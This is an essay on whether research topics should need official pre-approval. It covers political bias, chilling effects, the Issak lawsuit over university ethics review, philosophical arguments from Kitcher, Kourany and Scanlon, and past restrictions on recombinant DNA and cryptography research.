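In spring 2020 Chinese authorities required papers on the origin of COVID-19 to pass through a university committee, the education ministry and a government task force before submission to a journal. This was formally a review of publications, but it probably affected the choice of topic too, because few people will spend a year on a question when a task force may suppress the answer. The damage has lasted. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group reported that China had still not shared the genetic sequences of viruses from many early patients, which the group needed to assess where the pandemic came from.

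The Chinese government had an obvious interest in what research into the pandemic's origin found, and the research was valuable partly because its findings might embarrass the government. Wilholt's political argument, that citizens need knowledge their government has not steered, is strongest in cases like this. A government could also describe vetting such research as a safety measure, since a false claim about a pandemic's origin can do harm.

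Democracies have done milder versions of the same thing. Evans and colleagues mention officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency who tried in 2003 to suppress data on the human causes of climate change, and a Canadian government's controls on scientists whose work bore on climate policy. In August 2025 an American executive order required agencies to have senior political appointees review discretionary awards, including research grants. It also made peer reviewers' recommendations advisory and required awards, where applicable, to advance the president's policy priorities. Such an order stays in force until a president revokes it or a court sets it aside.

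An American scientist who is refused a grant can look for money elsewhere, but Chinese scientists had no similar way around a national ban on unapproved papers. American researchers and state governments can also sue. Georgetown Law's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts et al. v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr. et al* tracks a case in which states object to NIH grant decisions that were based on forbidden terms such as "gender identity". The court was still issuing orders in the case in January 2026.

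Courts have sometimes acted faster. The military academy at West Point required its staff to get permission before speaking to outside groups. The Hill's *Judge blocks West Point from enforcing faculty speech restrictions* (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the rule in May 2026, finding that it probably violated the free-speech rights of civilian professors. She accepted that courts owe the military some deference, but called the policy a "broad and standardless intrusion" that its stated reasons did not justify. Her complaint about missing standards resembles Chen's about ethics boards. Without written grounds for refusal, a court can't easily tell whether a request was refused for safety or political reasons.

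### How researchers censor themselves

A panel can discourage research it would have approved. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which uncertainty about a rule leads people to avoid things the rule allows.

Suppose the virologist is choosing between the bird flu study and a safer study of vaccines. She values the bird flu study at 10 and the vaccine study at 8. She doesn't know exactly what the panel will allow. If it refuses her after months of paperwork, she will have lost time and perhaps a grant, and the research she can still do will be worth only 3. With a 70% chance of approval, applying is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9, slightly less than the vaccine study. So she doesn't apply, although the panel would probably have approved the study.

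The panel never learns about her decision. Its records show few refusals, which its defenders can cite as proof that it hardly interferes with science. Younger colleagues notice which subjects cause trouble and choose others, and after some years the field may have few people left who could tell the panel what it is missing.

A panel is meant partly to discourage truly dangerous projects, so some of this effect is desirable. The loss comes when researchers avoid projects that are safe but look as though they might not be. Evans and colleagues argue that two popular remedies do not help much. One is to give scientific freedom extra weight when comparing a project's benefits and drawbacks, but if regulators decide case by case how much weight to give it, researchers are as uncertain as before. The other is to let research continue until the regulator has compelling evidence of danger, which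 only delays the uncertainty, because the regulator may still stop the work halfway through. A rule reduces the effect if it is clear enough for the virologist to predict the decision.

Nobody can count the studies that researchers never proposed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The best evidence would probably come from proposals that become narrower during review, and one such proposal is now before an American court.

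### The Issak lawsuit

Idil Issak, a doctoral student in anthropology at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, wants to interview Ethiopian women who work as domestic servants in the United Arab Emirates. Her doctoral committee approved the plan in November 2023, and she first applied to the university's ethics committee in February 2024. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2025) by the New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), the nonprofit that represents her, she has revised and resubmitted the application more than six times without getting approval.

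The complaint describes confusion more than censorship. The committee told Issak to get approval from an ethics committee in the Emirates, citing a health department standard that, she says, covers only clinical research in Abu Dhabi, where she did not plan to work. It also wanted a memo confirming that the study was culturally appropriate. In August 2024 it wrote that her application did not show that the project was the kind of research it reviews, but then told her to revise the application anyway. The full committee considers applications once a month, so each request for more information can delay her by weeks. She was entering her eighth year in a programme with an eight-year limit.

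Issak sued in June 2025, arguing that the requirement is an unconstitutional prior restraint. In the announcement from NCLA (2025), which was founded by Philip Hamburger, Issak says that the demand for nonexistent approvals increased the potential risk to the women. The suit covers only research that consists of communication, and excludes medical and federally funded studies.

Her lawyers rely on a comparison with journalism. The psychologist Russell Warne, a critic of ethics review, writes in the James G. Martin Center's *A Little-Known Lawsuit May Weaken University Ethics Boards* that a reporter may ask strangers how they plan to vote, but a political science student needs permission to ask the same question. The lawyers also cite *Chiles v. Salazar*, in which the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in 2026 that a Colorado ban on conversion therapy regulated a therapist's speech and not merely her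 conduct.

The University of Tennessee answers in its *Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the review depends on a study's risks and purpose, not on any message. It argues that a journalist may deliberately expose an interviewee to public scrutiny but a researcher should not, and adds that Issak would be acting in the university's name. Its most persuasive point is about the risk to the women. Migrant workers in the Emirates depend on their employers for permission to enter and stay, and Issak planned to study how they resist those employers. An employer who found out about the interviews could seriously harm the women, though Warne writes that it is unclear how the interviews could harm anyone.

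The two sides also disagree about whether review narrowed the project. Issak says she has kept only a quarter of what she first intended to study. The University of Tennessee replies that the later proceedings cannot be the cause, because she had already reported doing "only 25 percent" in May 2024. But by then she had been dealing with the committee for more than two months. And if she had cut the project before applying, hoping to get it approved, that would also be a chilling effect. NCLA's *Plaintiff's Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argues that the restraint itself chills her speech and that this gives her the right to sue.

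The university has asked the court to dismiss the case. The College Fix's *Student sues after U. Tennessee rejects research due to 'cultural appropriateness'* (2026) reports a trial date in May 2027, more than three years after the first application. A win for Issak would limit what state universities can require of people who only conduct interviews or surveys. It would not directly help a virologist, whose experiments involve much more than speaking with people. Warne told the same outlet that lawsuits and criminal charges already deal with harm from social research. Those remedies may be adequate when a researcher breaches confidentiality, but not when research causes an epidemic.

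The case also shows how far review can spread beyond its original purpose. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, a history based on US government archives, finds that federal officials thought about the social sciences when they wrote the rules, "just not very hard". The AAUP's *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research* reports that about 75% of the largest American research institutions then voluntarily extended review to work the rules did not cover. A panel that begins by reviewing research on a few dangerous viruses could widen its scope in the same way, especially if its members fear blame for whatever they leave out.

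### Bias without a panel

Defenders of pre-approval can reply that abolishing the panel would not end bias. Supervisors would still steer students towards some topics, funders would still choose among applications, and editors would still decide what to print, usually without publishing their reasons. For example, Issak alleges in her complaint that her adviser told her to choose between her doctorate and a lawsuit, and that the committee later rejected an application because he had not signed it. If so, one professor could stop the study without any formal finding that it was unsafe.

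Governments can also put pressure on researchers without a panel. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* describes a policy that penalised researchers through immigration law. The judge who suspended it concluded that it discriminated against one side of the debate over social media. Researchers did not need permission to start a study, but a foreign researcher who risked losing the right to live in the country would think carefully about the topic.

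The informal system tends to approve hazardous research. Evans and colleagues point out that scientists need publications to advance their careers and that publishers profit from printing them. Neither group is well placed to judge threats to national security, and some of the relevant information is classified. In 2005 the NSABB supported publishing a paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The editor of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

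This reply works against anyone who assumes that research without a panel is neutral, but it does not show that the panel's bias is no more harmful than the biases it replaces. A student with a hostile supervisor can look for another one, as Issak did, but nobody can go around a compulsory panel. For most topics that is a good reason to prefer the informal system. But if a single study could start an epidemic, it is dangerous for researchers to be able to get around a refusal, because the study needs only one lenient gatekeeper to go ahead.

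### Independence and stricter tests

If some panel is necessary, its design can make bias less likely. Evans and colleagues borrow two ideas from free speech law. The first is the separation of powers. Elected politicians have reasons to silence their critics, so many countries let independent judges strike down laws that restrict speech. Evans and colleagues would similarly separate the regulator of dual-use research from agencies under short-term electoral pressure, and staff it with people who have less to gain from exaggerating harm.

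Independence would help most against state control and funders who oversee their own projects. A board whose members served fixed terms, and whom NIH could neither appoint nor dismiss, would have no reason to please NIH. Who can appoint and dismiss members also matters for the federal review body in the 2026 US policy on pathogens. Independence would protect reviewers much less from blame, since the public will blame an independent board for an epidemic as readily as a government department. It would not change reviewers' own politics, and it may make political bias harder to correct because voters cannot remove board members.

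The other idea is to demand more justification for more intrusive restrictions. Withdrawing a grant is less intrusive than forbidding a scientist to publish. Before using the most intrusive measures, a regulator would have to pass a version of strict scrutiny by showing that it has a compelling interest, such as preventing a serious pandemic, and that nothing less restrictive would work. The last condition rules out a permanent ban when a temporary one would be enough. After scientists discovered what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin with no known antitoxin, they agreed to withhold its genetic sequence. They published it in 2015, once tests had shown that an existing antitoxin worked.

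A stricter test for refusal counteracts reviewers' habit of refusing when in doubt, and it makes decisions easier to predict, which reduces the chilling effect. Politically motivated reviewers would also have to explain which compelling interest they were protecting. Evans and colleagues use the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's theory of free speech to exclude political dangers from the list of such interests. But the test does nothing about reviewers who approve too readily, because it only makes refusal harder. A panel that assesses its own refusals will also usually find them justified, so a court or a second body needs to review them.

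### Reasons, appeals, deadlines and conflicts of interest

More ordinary rules can also help, the simplest being that a panel must publish its decisions with reasons. Publication is most useful against political bias, because outsiders can compare similar proposals and see whether the panel treats one side's topics more harshly. Honeycutt and Weiss support a set of reforms called the Mudd Code, which includes transparency and clear risk thresholds for ethics committees. Published approvals would also let critics of a funder see what it has allowed. But reviewers can always write a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds, and their fear of blame may grow when everyone can read who approved what.

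A panel's explanation for refusing hazardous research may itself be an information hazard. A panel that wrote "we refused this because it would show how to make the virus resist treatment" would be telling a hostile reader where to look. It could instead publish a general category and give the full reasons to the applicant and an outside auditor with security clearance. The public would then have to trust the auditor, and would have little reason to do so in a country like China.

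Appeals let a scientist correct a refusal that rests on a misunderstanding, as in the dispute over Abu Dhabi's rules. The University of Tennessee's Health Science Center has a written procedure for them, *Appeal of IRB Decisions* (2005). At the Knoxville campus, however, nobody at the university may override the committee's decisions under the committee's own procedures, as NCLA quotes them. An appeal that goes back to the same people is unlikely to remove their bias. Appeals can correct political bias and excessive caution, because scientists appeal against refusals. But nobody appeals against approvals, so a panel that favours its funder will never hear from the people its decision endangers. Letting a public health agency appeal against approvals would partly fix this.

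Deadlines prevent a committee from blocking a project by never deciding. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide promptly, go to court if they wanted to ban a film, and bear the burden of proof. A deadline rule also has to specify what happens when a panel misses the deadline. Automatic approval is sensible for interview studies but reckless for work on a virus that could cause a pandemic. Automatic refusal would let a panel block a project by delaying. For the most dangerous work, a missed deadline could instead send the proposal to a different body. Deadlines do not make reviewers' judgment fairer, and a hurried panel may fall back on its existing biases.

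Conflict-of-interest rules keep people from judging work that would benefit them or a close rival. They are the most direct remedy for approval bias among individual reviewers, but they would not have solved the problem at the NSABB, where the agency had the conflict rather than a particular member. They also do not address fear of blame, and they rarely treat political conviction as a conflict. In a small field they can do harm by excluding most of the people who understand an experiment, since those people may work or compete with the applicant. The Mudd Code proposes that each committee include a "science advocate" to argue for benefits that the other members have little incentive to notice. On a panel for dangerous pathogens, someone would need to argue just as hard on behalf of people outside the laboratory.

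## Harm through beliefs and harm through usable methods

An independent panel with fair procedures still has to know what harm it is supposed to prevent. In a study of forbidden knowledge, Kempner (2005) cites weapons of mass destruction and research on sexual practices that undermine social norms as examples of what people may consider too dangerous to know. Weapons research can let people do something new even if nobody's opinions change, whereas opponents of research on sexual practices fear the change in opinion itself.

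In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of a 2001 book, the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a pure case of a dangerous method. Researchers discover that cooking the right mixture of ordinary foods would cause an explosion far larger than the one at Hiroshima. Kitcher supposes that even people who think outside values should not constrain science might accept a duty not to do such research. His own best-known argument for restraint, however, is about dangerous beliefs.

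### Kitcher's case for leaving some questions alone

In the 1970s critics accused the biologist E. O. Wilson of lending scientific support to reactionary politics with his claims about human nature. Wilson replied that such political attacks damaged free inquiry. Kitcher asked in a 1997 article, and again in the 2001 book, why free inquiry should always take priority in such a conflict.

He imagines a society in which one group lives worse than everyone else, partly because people used to think its members naturally inferior. Hardly anyone defends that view in public now, but traces of it survive. Scientists propose to study whether members of the group are naturally less suited to some desirable role. Kitcher argues that they should not do so if five conditions hold:

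1. If people think the evidence supports the old belief, attitudes will partly revert to it. If they think the evidence refutes it, the remaining prejudice will hardly shrink.
2. A revival of the belief would make the group's lives worse, for instance because governments would cut social programmes, and nothing else about the research would noticeably improve them.
3. People give the belief more credence than the evidence warrants.
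4. The evidence will very probably be indecisive, so that a careful judge would give the belief a probability of about 0.5.
5. The bias is so strong that most people will treat this indecisive evidence as near proof.

The study then harms the group on average, even if the old belief is false. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the evidence will be indecisive and a 20% chance that it will clearly refute the belief. If L is the harm to the group from a revival of the belief and G is the benefit from a refutation, the expected effect on the group is 0.2G − 0.8L. The first two conditions put G close to zero, so the expected effect is negative. The group would benefit on average only if G were more than four times L. Kitcher adds the moral premise that nobody should undertake a project likely to make people who are already badly off worse off.

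He suspects that some research on sex, race and behaviour meets all five conditions. He claims only a provisional case for the first two, and says that establishing them would take detailed sociological work. He is more confident about the other three, because he reads the history of the field as a series of claims about natural inequality that the public accepted until someone exposed the mistakes.

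Critics could object that the same reasoning would have stopped Galileo and Darwin. Kitcher replies that they contradicted what nearly everyone around them believed, so the bias worked against their conclusions. Someone who announces a natural inequality today contradicts what academics say in public but agrees with what many other people privately think.

Kitcher concludes that scientists have a moral duty to refrain from the research where the five conditions hold. He calls a legal ban a further, "illegitimate" step. A ban would suggest that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth, and the banned researchers could pose as martyrs. He doubts that withdrawing public money would work better. He doesn't expect voluntary restraint to succeed either, since the scientists most attracted to the subject will be the ones who deny that the conditions hold. He ends by urging people to study when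 open debate works and what makes it fail.

In *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, the Canadian philosopher Mark Mercer separates three conclusions that someone could draw from Kitcher's reasoning: that researchers should abstain, that universities should discourage the research, or that governments should ban it. Mercer reports that Kitcher endorsed only abstention and remained undecided about the other two. Kitcher's 2001 book takes a firmer position, because he expects any official intervention to backfire. His argument therefore does not support topic pre-approval for this research, since a panel's refusal would also be an official intervention.

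### Kourany's three precedents

Janet Kourany, also a philosopher, wants more than voluntary restraint. In *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2016), she argued for tighter restrictions on research into cognitive differences between races and between men and women. She developed the argument in a chapter of Kourany and Carrier's *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (2020). Kourany sees a conflict between the right to free research and the right to equality, and looks for a solution in three cases where American policy already limits research to protect other rights:

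- A 1993 law made public money for biomedical research depend on including women and minority men, whom earlier studies had often left out.
- A 1974 law required review boards to protect the people who take part in federally funded health research.
- After scientists altered or rebuilt several dangerous viruses in the early 2000s, journal editors agreed to refuse papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. An expert report also called for review before such work begins, and the government set up the NSABB.

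Kourany uses the virus case to answer the objection that comparing groups is harmless in itself. On this view, the damage comes from a racist and sexist society, so society should change and scientists should carry on. She replies that virus research is also dangerous because of its surroundings, including terrorists and careless laboratories, and policymakers restrict it anyway.

Kourany therefore proposes similar constraints for the social sciences, including guidelines for weighing the harms of research against its benefits, codes of ethics, and a National Science Advisory Board for Social Research. The board could include leading social scientists and representatives of the public, such as advocates for racial, ethnic and gender groups. It would advise scientists and the government, though she also argues that research policy should rule out harmful comparisons altogether.

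The first two precedents differ greatly from what Kourany proposes. The 1993 law made researchers study more people, and under the 1974 law, as she says, scientists may still seek the same knowledge if they find a harmless way to get it. Her rule would bar them from pursuing the question at all. She says it would not censor any particular knowledge, because it would apply whichever group came out ahead. That makes the rule neutral between viewpoints, but American courts would still call it content-based.

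Kourany's case thus depends heavily on the comparison with viruses. She accepts that lower self-esteem and ambition are less harmful than a serious illness, but argues that they last much longer and affect most women and many men of colour, so the total harm could equal or exceed that from virus research. This is plausible if she means a few laboratory infections, but much less so if she means a pandemic. Evans and colleagues estimate that a bird flu virus that spread easily between humans could kill 20 million to 1.6 billion people if it stayed as deadly as the ordinary strain.

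A terrorist with a working method can do harm whatever other people believe. A claim that women are bad at mathematics, however, does harm when teachers, employers or women themselves accept it, and other people have a chance to talk them out of it.

### Replies and the evidence of harm

Mercer thinks Kitcher overestimates how much beliefs about groups affect the way people treat each other. A teacher who believes that boys are on average better at mathematics can still judge each girl by her own work. Mercer admits that some people do not behave like this, but thinks that for most people a commitment to fairness matters more than such beliefs. He offers no measurements to support this empirical claim. The claim also doesn't address the worry about governments, which make policy for groups and never meet most of the individuals in them.

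The philosopher Nathan Cofnas argues that hostility to research on group differences has damaged science. In his view, the public statements of prominent intellectuals have kept the field from correcting its mistakes, and social policies based on a false explanation of group differences may fail. Other defenders of the research add that if the feared genetic differences do not exist, stopping the research leaves an old prejudice untested. Kitcher would reply to this last point that, under his first condition, a refutation changes few minds.

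James Flynn, after whom the rise in average IQ scores between generations is named, asked whether critics really wished that nothing had been published on the subject in the past 34 years. The dispute had helped lead to the discovery of that rise, which shows that biology alone does not determine the scores. Kourany replies that Flynn ignores what researchers might have found if they had spent those years on something else, and points to newer work on the strengths of children in minority communities. As with false rejections, nobody can count the missed discoveries.

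The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin raised a more practical objection to abstaining, as reported in Eigi's *Two Millian Arguments* (2012). They argued that if conscientious scientists give up a subject, only those with no scruples about it will remain, and the published results may get worse. Kitcher answered in 2007 that nobody would take up some of the abandoned research, and that conscientious scientists could still criticise the rest.

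The two sides also disagree about whether the research does the harm Kourany describes. She relies partly on social psychology experiments. In one from 2006, women who read that genes explain women's lower achievement in mathematics did worse on a test than women who read that experience explains it. Steven Heine, one of the experimenters, concluded that merely hearing the genetic explanation lowered their performance. Critics say that this effect may not be reproducible, that experiments of this type produce small and inconsistent effects, and that journals have favoured positive results.

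Even if the effect is real, a lower score shortly after reading a passage is weak evidence of lifelong damage. Better evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists gave teachers random information about which pupils had potential. The pupils' results changed to match, which suggests that false beliefs about ability can be partly self-fulfilling. The effects were very small, although they tended to be largest for low-scoring children. They also came from beliefs about individual pupils, so it is unclear how much effect a scientific claim about a whole group would have.

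### Which harms discussion can correct

The classic argument against suppressing dangerous beliefs is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that people can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience", and that they need discussion to work out what experience means. If a popular opinion is false, critics can replace it. If it is true, they force its supporters to understand why, and if it is partly true, they may supply the missing part.

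Mill's argument suits harm through beliefs, because discussion can change the beliefs that cause the harm. If an employer refuses to hire women because of a bad study, a good reply to the study gives him a reason to change his mind.

The history of sex-differences research gives mixed evidence of how well open criticism corrects false claims. Kourany recounts that seventeenth-century scientists claimed women's brains were too cold and soft for rigorous thought, and that late eighteenth-century scientists thought women's skulls were too small for powerful brains. A century later, scientists warned that study would shrivel women's ovaries. Critics refuted each claim, as Mill would have hoped. But Kourany argues that a new claim always replaced the old one, and that women were harmed in the time it took to refute them.

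Kitcher also denies that Mill gives scientists an unlimited right to investigate. On his reading, Mill mainly wanted to protect people's freedom to choose how to live, and defended open debate because it helps them choose. Research that convinces members of a group that most careers are beyond them reduces that freedom. Kitcher thinks open debate works in some fields but fails where the evidence is unclear and the audience is biased. His later chapter on climate change, in Kourany and Carrier's book, is more pessimistic. It argues that once people have lost trust in the media, it is hard to see how anyone could rebuild a fair public debate.

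Others think the answer is better criticism. Eigi draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who says a scientific community produces knowledge only if it has public places for criticism, shared standards, a willingness to respond, and equality of intellectual authority among its members. Scientists could refuse to accept results from a field that ignores its critics, without stopping anyone from working in it. This could correct what scientists accept, but it would do less about Kitcher's fifth condition, which concerns a public that may believe the rejected study anyway.

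Open discussion, which Mill defends, also can't remove the harm caused by a true belief. It should lead more people to accept a true and hurtful finding, though it may correct the false conclusions they draw from it. For example, a true average difference between two groups would not show that the difference is permanent, or that any particular person should be refused a job.

Discussion can make a harmful method more dangerous. Suppose the virologist publishes a flawed procedure for making bird flu more transmissible. Colleagues who read it critically will find the flaw, as Mill says they should, and their correction will make the method work. If the procedure already works, no counter-argument can stop it from working. Open publication may help other scientists develop a vaccine, but that is a different benefit from correcting error, and the vaccine has to arrive before someone uses the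 method.

### Scanlon on instructions and opinions

A state that may suppress dangerous methods might use the same power against dangerous opinions. In 1972 Thomas Scanlon argued that a state can have the power to suppress such methods without having the power to suppress such opinions. Evans and colleagues explain his argument and apply it to dual-use research.

Scanlon considers a ban on publishing instructions for making explosives from everyday materials. Most people, even in a liberal country, would accept such a ban because of the danger. But revolutionary pamphlets can lead to violence too. If a risk of violence were enough to justify censorship, the government could ban much of the radical criticism that free speech exists to protect.

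He therefore asks which restrictions people could reasonably reject when they agree on a system of rights. A narrow ban on bomb instructions resembles a restriction on selling dangerous goods, and it leaves everyone free to form any political opinion and argue for it. People who want to govern themselves have good reason to reject a ban on revolutionary arguments, even if it would prevent the same number of deaths, because the government would be deciding which arguments they are fit to hear.

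Evans and colleagues conclude that a regulator may restrict data that would help someone cause a pandemic, since all reasonable people recognise that danger. It must not restrict climate research to spare the government embarrassment, or social research for fear of encouraging a protest movement. These limits would make it harder for regulators to present a political preference as a safety concern.

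Scanlon's theory raises the question of who decides which people are reasonable. A terrorist might deny that indiscriminate killing is wrong, and no neutral test will convince him. Evans and colleagues reply that anyone who denies this is rejecting every reason for regulating dual-use research, not just Scanlon's theory. That answer works for mass killing but would not settle a dispute over a danger that only some people recognise. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge that Scanlon changed his theory in 1978, treating autonomy as a good for governments to promote instead of a source of categorical rights. They admit that incitement to terrorism is a hard case because it is political speech, yet they see some reason to think that a sound principle would allow some restriction.

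Scanlon's argument counts against banning research on group differences for fear of what readers will conclude, because such a ban treats readers as unable to judge evidence. Kitcher could reply that the people who suffer are often not the readers. A woman who loses her job because her employer believed a study never got to decide whether it was convincing. She may have a reasonable objection to a system that protects the study. But Scanlon protects a revolutionary pamphlet even though the people it endangers could object in the same way.

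His example also concerns instructions that already exist. A topic panel acts before anyone has written instructions, so it also needs an argument that research on the topic will produce them.

### Cases that mix the two

Some findings both change what people believe and give them a method they can use. In 2002 researchers in New York built a working poliovirus from scratch. They said they did it to warn that terrorists might be able to make biological weapons without obtaining a natural virus. Governments needed to hear that warning, but the experiment also showed a way to make such a virus. By Scanlon's reasoning, a regulator could restrict the procedure and leave the scientists free to publish the warning. Readers would then have to take the evidence on trust, and some danger would remain, because knowing that something is possible can encourage others to try it.

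A method can also work by changing beliefs. If a psychologist found which messages best recruit people to a violent movement, propagandists could use the finding as a method immediately. But the people they target could still hear replies, and the same finding might help others write better ones. Discussion therefore offers some protection, unlike in the poliovirus case, though less if the messages work by discouraging people from listening to critics.

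Other usable knowledge does harm short of mass violence. Kitcher discusses genetic tests that predict disease, which can let an insurer refuse cover or an employer reject an applicant. The tests can do this harm without changing the insurer's opinion of sick people. A law against genetic discrimination can prevent much of the harm without stopping the research, though Kitcher complained that governments had done almost nothing about it in more than a decade. So a possible harmful use doesn't alone justify refusing a topic. It also matters how bad the worst use would be and whether anyone could prevent it later.

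General theories are harder to classify, because a dangerous method may follow from a theory that contains no instructions. Scientists sometimes answer that they do pure research and leave its uses to others. Kitcher thinks they have to justify this defence. He imagines a range of cloning researchers, from an embryologist who only wants to understand development to a breeder who only wants better pigs. The researchers in between want both in slightly different proportions, so any line between science and technology would be arbitrary. He adds that scientists can honestly ignore practical uses that are very hard to foresee, but they deceive themselves if they ignore uses that ought to be obvious.

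By that standard, Einstein had no reason to think about the bomb when he worked on relativity, because too many discoveries still lay between them. A physicist who could see that only one or two steps were missing would have had good reason to think about it. Scanlon's argument would then support restricting publication of those last steps, while the theory could remain open to everyone.

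## How past restrictions on hazardous knowledge turned out

Scientists and governments have several times held back knowledge for fear that someone would use it to kill people or let something deadly escape from a laboratory. Critics of pre-approval argue that reviewers misjudge the value of research and that gatekeepers put their own interests first, and there are some examples of both in these cases. But most of the restrictions applied to methods, funding or publication, and few stopped a topic outright, so they are an imperfect test of how a panel that approves topics would work.

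### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could splice DNA from one organism into DNA from another. They usually grew the product, recombinant DNA, in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science* by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), warned that such DNA might spread from laboratory bacteria to people and animals, with unpredictable effects. The eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might make bacteria toxic or resistant to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that they had no evidence of actual harm and that the pause might hold back some worthwhile research.

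Many scientists protested the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and decided to replace the pause with rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead under containment that matched the estimated risk. Only a few kinds of experiment had to wait, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines at first bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily.

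The rules soon looked too strict. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, traces how NIH loosened them. A December 1978 revision set up a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. By then David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to make the guidelines voluntary. In 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

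The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of this research had not accidentally produced a single new epidemic pathogen, despite early fears that it might. In the foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the research guidelines, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the guidelines and the 1975 Asilomar conference delayed the field by two or three years at most. He still considers the caution prudent given what was known at the time, though he served three terms on the NIH committee and may be generous to it. Fredrickson himself complains that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because they restricted the experiments needed to assess those risks.

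The case only partly supports the objection about foresight. The scientists at Asilomar recognized the value of the research, expecting it to transform molecular biology and to have significant practical uses, though it had none yet. They overestimated the hazard, but they had allowed for that by recommending that the rules change as knowledge improved. Walters thinks the worst fault of the 1976 guidelines was the lack of a clear procedure for revising them.

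Bias is harder to find. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH would be regulating research it paid for, the same conflict of interest that later affected the NSABB. If NIH was biased towards approval, nobody suffered for it, because there was no epidemic. NIH also faced pressure in the other direction from members of Congress, who introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 to regulate the research by statute, some with penalties. None became law. If one had passed, relaxing the rules might have taken another act of Congress, as happened with the Delaney Clause. NIH also added 14 members to its committee in 1978, including six non-biologists. Fredrickson feared that lay members would not understand the science, but the enlarged committee relaxed the rules, and he came to support having them.

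The committee lost its remaining role much later. NIH (2018) proposed removing it from the guidelines and did so the following year. NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. They apply only to research that uses recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they cover altering harmless yeast but may not cover growing a dangerous natural virus. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft policy that would also cover toxins, prions and natural agents that cause human disease. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including studies that NIH does not fund.

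The draft is more lenient about low-risk work. According to a comparison from NIH (2026), one member of a local biosafety committee could approve several kinds of low-risk experiment that now need the whole committee's approval. The new policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants. NIH would keep the first decision on any request to lower containment for the two most dangerous groups of pathogens. The public has until 19 October 2026 to comment, and the old guidelines apply until NIH finishes the new policy.

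### Academic cryptography

Unlike the biologists who restricted their own work in 1974, cryptographers faced a government agency that wanted to restrict theirs. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the work in cryptography, the study of codes that keep messages secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles that underlie modern cryptography. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign messages and protects American ones. Wallerstein (1982) explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the government feared foreign states would adopt codes the NSA could not easily break, would notice weaknesses in the codes they already used, and might learn how to attack American ones.

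In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned an engineering society that was about to host a symposium on cryptography that it and its authors could face prosecution under arms-export law. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told the cryptographer Martin Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students let him present their papers in their place in case the government prosecuted, which it never did.

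The government also used patent law. George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, had decided to "err on the side of national security". After protests, the government withdrew both orders in 1978.

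Inman then looked for a lasting way to control academic work. He tried to get a law like the one on nuclear secrets, but neither Congress nor the White House was interested. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of academics, administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the NSA could ask for a review by five people, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser.

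By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found only two with implications for national security, both of which it settled to everyone's satisfaction. Davida had dissented from the proposal because he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory, but it did not. The system lasted about a decade and collapsed as uses for cryptography multiplied. The system's success is weak evidence that other fields could copy it. Wallerstein notes that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA understood the subject. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, since journals were reviewing papers at the same time.

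The National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, used to consult the NSA about grant proposals in cryptography. The NSA approved one from Ron Rivest at MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, the system that by 2014 protected most encrypted internet traffic. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, an internal NSA history says the proposal was worded too generally for reviewers to spot the threat, and suggests that the agency would otherwise have tried to derail it. This is good evidence for critics of pre-approval, because the decision was a mistake by the NSA's own standards but now looks very useful.

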